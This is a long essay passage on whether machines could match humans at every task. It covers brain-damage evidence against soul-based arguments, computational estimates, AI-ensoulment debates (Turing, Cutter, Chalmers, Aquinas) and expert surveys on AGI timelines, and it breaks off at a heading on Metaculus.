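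This study provides stronger evidence than brain scans of healthy people would, because a region can be active during a task without being needed for it. But only six of the questions were indeterminate, and earlier, smaller studies differ on which regions matter most. The exact region matters less here than the fact that a local injury can impair a person's ability to tell whether a conclusion follows. That ability is very close to the insight into logic that Menuge attributes to the soul.

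Anaesthesia affects many more abilities at once. An anaesthetist can inject propofol, which makes it harder for nerve cells to fire, and within about a minute the patient stops answering questions. A smaller dose only makes her drowsy and slow. Her abilities return as her body clears the drug.

### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. A news article from the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes an effect that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga discovered in such patients in the 1960s. If an experimenter briefly shows an object on the patient's left, only the right half of the brain receives the information. The patient knows what the object is but can't say its name, since speech usually depends on the left half.

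Some later researchers have questioned how general these effects are. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes tests on a new group of adults between one and six years after surgery. Patients with a complete cut did well when the same half of the brain received the information and controlled the response, but poorly when the information had to cross over. One patient still had the splenium, the rear part of the bundle, and showed no such problem. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found a matching pattern in brain activity, with widespread disruption to the networks linking the two halves only after a complete cut.

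These results don't show that the surgery creates two minds. *Visual integration across fixation* reports experiments in which a split-brain patient could no longer combine information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately. The researchers think the patient's conscious mind remained unified.

If they are right, a dualist can say that the patient still has one soul, but then the patient's difficulty in naming the object is harder to explain. A single soul that receives information from both halves of the brain and controls both should be able to learn from the right half that the object is a spoon and make the left half say "spoon". Instead, the information seems to need a physical route between the two halves.

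### The brain as the soul's instrument

Dualists usually reply that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano. A broken string spoils the music, but this doesn't show that the piano composed the piece. Similarly, brain damage would affect what people can do even if the soul were the source of their abilities.

The reply is correct that impaired performance can't refute the existence of a soul, since both a physicalist and a dualist of this kind expect brain injuries to impair performance. But in the analogy, a pianist at a broken piano still knows how the piece goes. If the brain were likewise only a means of expression, an injured patient should reach the right conclusion but have trouble reporting it, and a patient under anaesthesia should be awake but unable to move. Instead, some patients seem to lose the ability to work out the answer, and people usually remember nothing from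 deep anaesthesia.

A dualist can answer that the soul needs the brain to think, at least while it is united with a body. Aquinas held a view like this. He believed the intellect has no organ of its own but depends on mental images, which require a bodily organ, and he observed that damage to this organ can stop people from understanding even things they already knew. So Mole and colleagues' results would probably not have surprised him.

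This version of the reply fits the evidence better, but it makes the soul's effect on performance harder to find. Each time scientists show that an ability depends on some part of the brain, the defender can say that the soul needs that part too. To support premise 2, the defender would have to identify something people do that brain activity does not fully explain. Neuroscience is far from complete, so such a thing might exist, but there is currently no positive evidence that it does.

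### Can a computer simulate a brain?

Even if the brain produces every human ability, it doesn't follow that a computer could reproduce them. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a computer with enough time and memory can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following definite rules. Nearly all logicians accept it. The *physical* Church–Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If this is true, a program could calculate what a brain would do next from a description of the brain and its surroundings.

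Nobody has proved the physical thesis. In its favour, physicists can usually solve their equations on computers to whatever accuracy they need. A program can handle chance by using random numbers with the right probabilities. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum computer, though it may take far too long. Mathematicians have found equations from physics with solutions that no computer can calculate, but these require unusual starting conditions that may never occur in nature. Penrose thinks the brain is a real exception to the thesis.

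The simulation also doesn't have to be perfect. Brains are noisy, and a person can still add up a bill when a few of her nerve cells fire at slightly the wrong moment. A simulation with errors smaller than this noise might soon be thinking about something different from the original person, but it should be about as good at arithmetic.

The amount of information in a brain seems to be finite, though large. *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (2015), by Thomas Bartol and colleagues, estimated that the synapses (connections between nerve cells) in part of a rat's brain come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. One synapse could therefore store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Carroll puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 700 trillion. If human synapses are similar, they could hold about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 400 terabytes.

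Brains may store information in other ways too, but physics seems to limit how much they can hold. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ℏ*c* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light and ℏ is a constant from quantum physics. For a sphere with the size and mass of a brain, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴² bits, which is far more than anyone could store but still finite. So if thinking depends on the brain alone, a person has no unlimited inner capacity that a finite machine must lack.

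### How much computation would it take?

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many basic arithmetic operations a computer would need to perform each second. One of his methods starts with the synapses:

1. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
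3. A computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The third step is the least certain. If important processing also happens through slow chemical changes inside cells, the true figure could be higher.

Another method uses the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This limits how much ordinary computation it could do, provided each operation erases at least one bit.

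Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ |
| One Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 H100 chips, as in a data centre xAI opened in 2024 | about 10²⁰ |
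| Very unlikely to be too little, according to Carlsmith | 10²¹ |

So one chip may already do as many operations as a brain needs, and the larger data centres are not far below the top of Carlsmith's range. But a computer also needs memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take about 5,000 of them to hold the 400 terabytes estimated above. Each H100 also uses up to 700 watts, about 35 times as much as a brain.

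These comparisons make it unlikely that a lack of raw computing power is a barrier in principle. They don't show that machines will match humans soon, because Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software and doesn't address how to find it. In 2022, no available software let an H100 do everything a person does.

### Brains as an existence proof

Many people who expect machines to match humans rely on a simple argument that doesn't need any estimate of computing power:

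1. A human being is a physical system.
2. Human beings do every human task.
3. So at least one kind of physical system can do every human task.
4. There is no barrier in principle to building another physical system with the same abilities.
5. So machines could in principle do every human task.

The argument is strong for anyone who accepts premise 1. It doesn't require the physical Church–Turing thesis, because the machine could use the same physics as a brain instead of simulating it. A believer in the soul will reject premise 1, so the argument can't persuade her without the evidence about closure and brain damage. Premise 4 is also an assumption, but a reasonable one, since human bodies already build new brains from food, and no known law of physics lets matter take this form in a womb but never in a laboratory. Still, if engineers could succeed only by growing a human brain, some people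 would hesitate to call the result a machine.

Knowing that something is possible is very little help in working out how to do it, and not much help in predicting the cost or date. Birds showed that things heavier than air can fly, but the aeroplanes that eventually worked did not flap their wings. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have understood roughly how since the 1930s, but no fusion power station supplies electricity to homes. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, which works only because the Sun is so massive. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and engineers might not find a much quicker method for a long time.

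### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

Some critics of AI argue for a limit without mentioning a soul. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation. But they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create a system with human-like cognition by training it on data.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and suitable human behaviour. She has to find a program, no longer than some given length, that behaves suitably at least slightly more often than guessing would. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, they prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a computer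 would finish 100² steps almost instantly, but even a very fast one would need many lifetimes to finish 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) traces the error in the impossibility proof to an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed in the data. The proof shows that learning is intractable for the worst of a very wide class of distributions. Human behaviour follows only one of these distributions, which may be much easier to learn than the worst.

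Codes show how large the difference can be. Suppose each "situation" is a message and the "suitable behaviour" is its encrypted form. A short program can do the encryption, but if the code is good, nobody knows a feasible way to learn it from examples, or even to do noticeably better than guessing. A method that could learn everything would have to break such codes, but learning to hold a conversation doesn't require that unless human conversation is as patternless as a good code.

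The theorem evidently doesn't apply to conversation. If it did, even a small improvement on guessing should have been out of reach, but language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and some have passed Turing tests.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that conversation is only part of cognition and that the hardest parts remain. To repair the proof this way, they would have to say which situations are the hard ones and show that learning is intractable for those. *Barriers* adds that a repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for each learning system finding some patterns easier than others. For example, a system that is very bad at breaking codes might be well suited to human language.

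Even a successful repair would show only that one method is too slow. Engineers could still try to copy the brain's structure, or combine learning with hand-written programs.

### Are minds too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines cannot, even in principle, equal human intelligence. They think human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. The parts of such a system and their interactions keep changing, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to its future. They conclude that no mathematical model can describe such a system well enough to reproduce what it does. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they argue, no computer can match the human mind.

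A machine doesn't have to predict a person in order to perform as well as she does. People are indeed hard to predict. Nobody can predict the weather in a particular town a year from now, and a brain is probably harder to predict than the weather. But two students can prove the same theorem in different ways without either predicting what the other would write, and a machine that wrote a third valid proof would have done as well as both of them.

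Landgrebe and Smith might answer that a machine can't cope with new situations unless it models the human system that does. This needs a separate argument, because a machine might cope in some other way. They also say machines will not master human language, but later Turing test results count against this, at least for conversations of a few minutes. Their case is stronger for work that lasts months or years, in which circumstances keep changing and old data become less useful. But people also cope badly with some of these changes, so a machine could match them without handling every one.

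## Could a machine be given a soul?

Suppose that humans have immaterial souls and that nothing without a soul can do some task that people can do. Machines could still match humans if some of them had souls. Premise 4 of the argument from the soul rules this out, but it is often given little support. According to Mind Matters' *Defending Why We're More than Machines* (2023), if the soul is the ground of consciousness, rational deliberation and free will, this would "probably rule out" machines that are conscious as people are. But it would rule out only machines without souls. A human embryo, like a machine, is made of ordinary matter, and people who believe in souls think it has one or will get one.

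### Turing's reply to the theological objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered what he called the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to other animals or machines, so they cannot think.

Turing could not accept any part of this, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. He would have found the argument more convincing if it had put animals on the same side as people, because he thought that living things differ more from lifeless ones than people do from other animals. He also thought that the dividing line would look arbitrary to someone of another religion. (His example was a supposed Muslim belief that women have no souls, which Islam does not teach.)

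Turing's main reply is that the objection restricts God's omnipotence. Believers accept that God cannot make one equal to two, but Turing thought they should also accept that God is free to give an elephant a soul. We might expect God to do this only if a mutation also gave the elephant a brain good enough "to minister to the needs of this soul". Turing thought the same argument applied to machines. He suggested that people find this harder to accept only because they think God is less likely to consider a machine suitable.

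Turing also denied that building such machines would usurp God's power to create souls. He argued that it would do so no more than having children does, since in both cases people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". This also answers the argument that no machine will have a soul because, as Catholicism teaches, God creates each soul directly. Children have souls that their parents could not make, so the inability of engineers to make a soul does not rule out a machine having one.

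Turing called all this "mere speculation". He was not impressed by theological arguments, and pointed out that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible to argue against the theory that the Earth moves.

His reply shows at most that God *could* give a machine a soul, but premise 4 is that no machine *will* have one. If God had decided never to give souls to machines, engineers could do nothing about it. A believer who relies on this possibility needs evidence that God made that decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such evidence as "not particularly thick on the ground".

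A believer might also deny that God could give a machine a soul. In a footnote, Turing mentions Aquinas's claim that God cannot make a man without a soul. Since Aquinas took the soul to be the form of the living body, a man without one would be a contradiction. Perhaps "a machine with a soul" is a contradiction too, because anything with a soul is a living being and therefore not a machine. But this affects only whether we call the result a machine. If engineers assembled a device and God gave it a soul, it could still do whatever a soul makes possible.

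In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) defends the theological objection. He argues that it is not the "pushover" that Turing and later writers took it to be, and concludes that Turing's response fails. This conclusion is plausible if the response had to show that machines will have souls, since Turing gives no evidence that they will. But even if the response fails, a defender of the objection still needs a reason to think that God gives souls to people and will never give one to a machine, and Turing's statement of the objection includes no such reason.

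### The AI ensoulment hypothesis

Cutter (2025), in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, asks how likely it is that some future AI systems will have immaterial souls. He assumes that substance dualism is true of humans and that engineers eventually build an AGI. He defines an AGI as a machine that does more or less any task as well as a typical human, and whose functional organisation (how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of) resembles a brain's, at least abstractly. On these assumptions, Cutter thinks we should give the hypothesis a probability of more than about 0.25, but he does not think we should be confident that it is true.

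Cutter points out that souls presumably do not join bodies at random. Anyone who is sure that the next human embryo will get a soul believes that a soul joins matter whenever the matter meets certain conditions. This holds even if God creates every soul, since God may do so reliably under those conditions. The question is whether a machine could meet them.

One of his arguments is an analogy with aliens. Imagine that we meet creatures made of green goo that use language, make art and have governments, and that their nervous systems process information roughly as ours do. If humans have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that these aliens have them too. But a human-like AI also resembles us in behaviour and organisation and differs from us in material. Anyone who takes souls seriously for the aliens and not for the AI must therefore name something that a soul requires, that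 humans and aliens have, and that the AI lacks. Cutter considers several candidates:

| Proposed requirement | Cutter's answer |
|---|---|
| Being alive | Future AI systems might copy themselves, regulate themselves, take in energy and expand onto new hardware. It is also unclear why a soul would require life in any narrower sense. |
| Having purposes that do not come from a designer | Scientists might create a dog only because they want cute, floppy ears, but its ears would still be for hearing. |
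| Not being an artefact | If scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule, it would very plausibly get a soul. |
| Having a body that physical causes alone do not control | Nobody has observed this in humans or aliens. We would believe it of the aliens only because we already thought they had souls. |

His other argument starts from how a human body suits a soul. The brain has detailed internal states that track its surroundings, so a soul can learn about the world through it. The body can do enough different things to express a complicated mental life, and memories stored in the brain can help with reasoning, like notes on a scratch pad. A soul could learn little through a rock except the rough temperature of the air, and could not use it to act. Cutter conjectures that any physical system that is "fit to possess" a soul will have one. Fitness seems to depend only on behaviour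 and functional organisation, so a human-like machine would be fit to possess one too.

Cutter assumes the machine can already do what people do, whereas the argument from the soul says a machine would need a soul to do so. But his reasoning can be adapted, because Menuge thinks a human brain by itself also lacks the soul's powers. If such a brain is still fit to receive a soul, a machine with the same organisation should be too, even if it could not do every human task beforehand.

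### Objections to Cutter

Cutter thinks the most serious worry may be that digital computers are, in effect, deterministic. Engineers design them so that chance events among their atoms do not affect their behaviour. Some dualists believe that the brain, by contrast, amplifies tiny quantum events into differences in behaviour. If free choice requires some indeterminism, a soul joined to an ordinary computer could act on its choices only by forcing the circuits to do what their structure prevents.

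He replies that a deterministic computer might receive a soul with a kind of agency that does not require indeterminism, and that future computers may not be deterministic. Engineers can already connect a computer to a device that generates random numbers from quantum events, so determinism seems to be a feature of some designs, not a permanent barrier.

Determinism also suggests an experiment. Researchers could start two computers in the same physical state, run the same AI program on both with the same inputs, and compare the outputs. Suppose that someone thinks it 50% likely that the machines have souls. She is certain that computers without souls would give matching outputs, and thinks that computers with souls would do so half the time. If the outputs match, the probability that the machines have souls falls to

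(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If they differ, it rises to 1. Real results would be much harder to interpret, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. This order can vary between runs, so two computers may give different answers for ordinary reasons.

Another difference between the aliens and the AI seems to weaken Cutter's analogy. Unlike the aliens, present language models learned their behaviour from human writing, so they might talk about their inner lives because people do. Cutter argues that a thing's history probably makes no difference to whether it has a soul, but history can still affect how good its behaviour is as evidence.

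This is a good objection in general, but someone who uses the argument from the soul can't rely on it. Premise 3 says that no machine could match human performance, by imitation or any other means, unless it had a soul. If a machine did match humans at every task, anyone who accepts that premise would have to conclude that it had a soul.

### Chalmers and the replacement of neurons

Cutter compares his hypothesis to David Chalmers's view. Chalmers thinks consciousness is not physical, but does not believe in a separate soul. He holds that a law of nature connects consciousness with functional organisation, so that two systems with the same organisation have the same kind of experience, whether they are made of cells or silicon.

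His best-known argument for this, from *The Conscious Mind* (1996), imagines the gradual replacement of someone's brain:

1. Surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that receives the same signals and sends the same signals at the same times. The rest of her brain works as before, and so does she.
2. They continue until her brain is entirely silicon. At every stage, she behaves exactly as she would have done anyway.
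3. Suppose that the silicon brain has no experiences. Then her experience must either have vanished suddenly or faded gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a small part of one, removed all of it. This would be unlike anything else we know about how the brain and experience are related.
5. If it faded, then at some stage she looks at a red apple and has only a faint experience of pink, but she sincerely says that she sees bright red. She is rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about her own experience.
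6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the silicon brain probably has experiences too.

For a property dualist such as Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is a non-physical property and not a separate thing, this is a strong argument. It is weaker against someone who believes in a soul. She already thinks the soul leaves the body at death, and may think it leaves all at once, so a sudden loss is less strange to her. She would still have to explain why one particular chip made the soul leave.

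A believer can also reject step 1. If the soul affects when neurons fire, a chip that responds only to physical signals will sometimes fire when the original neuron would not have. As the surgeons replace more neurons, the woman should begin to fail at whatever task requires a soul. If she does not, either the neurons never needed the soul's help or the soul has started to work through the chips. In either case, the soul would not limit what silicon can do.

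Chalmers's position shows that someone can consistently believe that the mind is not physical and also expect machines to have minds. The argument does not show that chips could ever replace every neuron, and nobody can do this experiment yet.

### An argument from Aquinas for chatbots with souls

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a soul. Most commentators were dismissive, but some of Aquinas's modern followers treat language as the clearest sign of an immaterial intellect, which suggests this argument:

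1. Anything that uses sentences such as "the book is blue" to attribute a general quality to a particular thing knows universals.
2. Anything that knows universals has an immaterial intellect.
3. Chatbots use sentences in this way.
4. So chatbots have an immaterial intellect.

The fact that a chatbot runs on physical circuits does not show that it lacks an immaterial intellect. Aquinas's followers think that people have one, even though people speak with the help of physical brains.

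In *Does AI Have a Soul?*, the theologian Lazzari (2025) rejects claims that AI systems have souls and argues that they lack genuine abstraction and intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something. If he is right, step 3 is false. For Aquinas, people get the concept of blue by perceiving blue things and abstracting what they have in common. A chatbot trained only on text has never perceived a book. It writes "blue" because the word is likely to come next, so it does not attribute a colour to anything. Step 1 also fails if "uses" means only producing grammatical sentences, because fluent language is a sign of knowing universals only when the speaker has abstracted them from real things.

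This seems a fair answer to the argument for chatbots, but it gives premise 4 only limited support. Many newer models learn from images as well as text, and a robot can have cameras and hands. A follower of Aquinas can reply that finding statistical patterns in pictures is still not abstraction, but she would then need evidence beyond a future machine's performance to show that it is not abstracting. Even if a chatbot's sentences are no evidence of a soul, it doesn't follow that no machine will ever have one.

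### Why would only human bodies have souls?

Religious writers disagree about what machines could become. *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts Cutter, a Catholic, with Pope Leo, who writes in paragraph 233 of his encyclical that no computational system can "create a heart that gives itself". Cutter does not claim that a machine could create its own soul, which narrows their disagreement.

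Theologians discuss whether AI could bear the image of God, which the Bible ascribes to human beings, more often than whether it could have a soul. The two questions are different, but the disagreement over the first shows how open the matter is. Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?*, describes three positions. Marius Dorobantu thinks that only humans can bear this image, since even advanced AI could not have a personal relationship with God. Noreen Herzfeld describes AI as made in the image of humans, and has since proposed widening the image of God to include it. Braden Molhoek argues that an AGI would bear God's image because it could do creative work. Although Dorobantu reserves God's image for humans, in *Could Robots Become Religious?* he finds theology more open to religious robots than naturalistic approaches are, since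 these tie religion closely to human bodies, needs and evolution.

To support premise 4, a believer needs a reason why souls join human bodies but never artefacts. Dorobantu's appeal to a relationship with God could provide one only if God would never enter into such a relationship with a machine, and whether God would is much the same question as whether a machine could be given a soul.

Aristotle's followers offer a more independent reason. They think that a living thing has its own inner source of growth and activity, whereas an artefact is a collection of parts that somebody has arranged. Aristotle discusses what would happen if someone planted a wooden bed. Anything that grew from it would be wood, not another bed, because the bed's shape came from the carpenter. On this view, a soul is that inner source, and a computer lacks one for the same reason a bed does.

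This explains why beds and present computers have no souls, but it may not cover every machine. Cutter's embryo would grow by itself even though it was assembled in a laboratory, so the test is how a thing works once it exists, not whether somebody built it. Cooper (2025) argues in *Examining Aristotle's Substance* that advances in AI autonomy could justify rethinking the line between artefacts and natural substances. An Aristotelian can object that even a machine that repaired itself and built others like it would only be carrying out its designers' plan. But we would not conclude that an oak had no inner source of growth if God had designed the acorn.

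## When do experts expect machines to match humans at every task?

Most forecasters treat matching humans at every task as an engineering problem and estimate how long it will take, without discussing whether humans have a soul. Their answers range from the next few years to the next century, partly because they have answered different questions.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known estimates come from surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the October 2023 survey. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

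As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, some participants answered a question about HLMI and others answered one about full automation of labour. The definitions were:

- **HLMI** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Full automation of labour** exists "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation reaches that point "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

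Both groups also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it makes no difference whether employers would choose to use the machines.

Taken together, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the question about full automation of labour gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

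### Why the gap is puzzling

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation would be fully automatable. Full automation of labour therefore can't arrive later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Yet the researchers forecast full automation 69 years later than HLMI.

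Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions at random to different people, with hundreds in each group, so the groups should have had much the same views. The gap between their answers must come mostly from the questions, and no individual researcher has to have contradicted herself.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two groups answered differently. They suggest a framing effect, in which how a question is presented changes people's answers, and they point to two differences. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The people asked about full automation had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated.

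The assumption about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. The forecast for full automation reaches 10% in 2037. The HLMI forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is perhaps around 30% in 2037. Disruption alone would reduce 30% to 10% only if the researchers thought there was a two-in-three chance of science being derailed within 14 years, and it would be surprising if most of them believed that.

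The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Respondents who have just named an occupation they expect to be among the last automated have a particular obstacle in mind, while those asked about "high-level machine intelligence" may imagine one very clever machine and not think about the tasks that are hardest to automate, even though the definition includes them.

There is some evidence that the researchers read the HLMI question loosely. Their median answer gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that this makes no sense, because a machine that can do everything better than people, by quite different means, will not be just slightly better. The answers could be consistent, since a machine might be far ahead at most professions and barely ahead at its worst one. Still,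 10% is low enough to suggest that many respondents were thinking of a machine roughly as good as a person, which is much less than the definition requires.

Some of the 774 respondents may also have read the question about full automation as one about adoption, despite the instruction. Even a specialist review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

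The two dates can't both be right. The HLMI date may be too early, the full automation date may be too late, or both. Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But this supports the HLMI date less than it seems to, because machines won't match humans at every task until the slowest area, not just the median one, reaches human level.

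### How the answers become a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

The resulting date may differ from the one a typical researcher would give. Suppose half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100. The average curve would stay at 50% between those years. Similarly, the 10% chance by 2027 does not mean that most researchers gave 10%. The average would be the same if one researcher in five gave 50% and the rest gave 0%.

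*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both fitting and averaging require judgement calls. The choice of summary can affect the forecast date. In the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, or about 2116. The averaged curve for the same survey gives 2136, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same respondents.

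The form of the question matters more. In 2023, half of the participants estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others estimated the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, people asked for years gave even odds by 2040, while people asked for probabilities gave even odds by 2057. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so 2047 is best treated as the middle of a wide range. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should take them as rough estimates.

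### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts conducted a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
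|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical and any bias in it should affect each survey in a similar way. In 2016, experts expected HLMI in 45 years. By the end of 2024, they expected it in 18 years. Eight years had passed, so the expected date had moved 19 years earlier. Nearly all of that shift came after the summer of 2022, which was a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

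Between 2022 and 2023, the date researchers expected for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers already expected machines to do most of these tasks within a decade, so those dates had little room to move. But for 15 of the 18 tasks included in all three surveys, the dates had moved later since 2016.

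The 2024 answers were published more than 18 months after they were given. The respondents had not seen the mathematical results of September and October 2026 or any recent ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Who answered

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take part in the fourth survey and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

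Low response rates are a problem if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also compared the people who replied with those who did not, and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were about 16% less likely than average to take part. These researchers expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a sample with its full share of them would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

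The sample also seems to include too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Their employees know more than anyone else about the newest systems, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would improve the forecast.

A larger problem is that predicting when machines will do *every* task requires not only knowledge of AI but also some idea of what electricians, nurses and judges do all day. Most machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of this, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may also lack general forecasting skill.

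### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

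- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same article has a different summary, in which the system must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens at all, the experts' median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

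It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance by 2050. The date assumes that the panel does agree at some point before 2100, so it has to be combined with the 80%:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The calculation is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions, and those medians may come from different people. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 90% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 25%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 25%.

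### Predicting what a panel will say

The institute asks what its panelists will say because there is no agreed test for AGI, so someone has to judge whether it has arrived. This approach has already led the institute to misreport one forecast, about how fast AI will have progressed by 2030. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match. The institute first reported this as if experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, then corrected its report after objections from critics, including a writer who uses the name titotal.

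The two claims are different. If every panelist were certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid" and the rest would choose something slower, they would all answer 23%, but none would think "rapid" had a 23% chance of winning the vote.

The AGI question does not have this fault, since panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree. But they were still forecasting a vote, so a panelist who expects a suitable machine in 2045 might reasonably say 2050, to allow time to test it in every occupation and more time to persuade the doubters. A majority could also agree too early, for example if they were impressed by a system that nobody had tested on most kinds of work.

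Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who took part, 22.3% said that such a system exists now, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. The sample is small and may not be representative.

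### Metaculus

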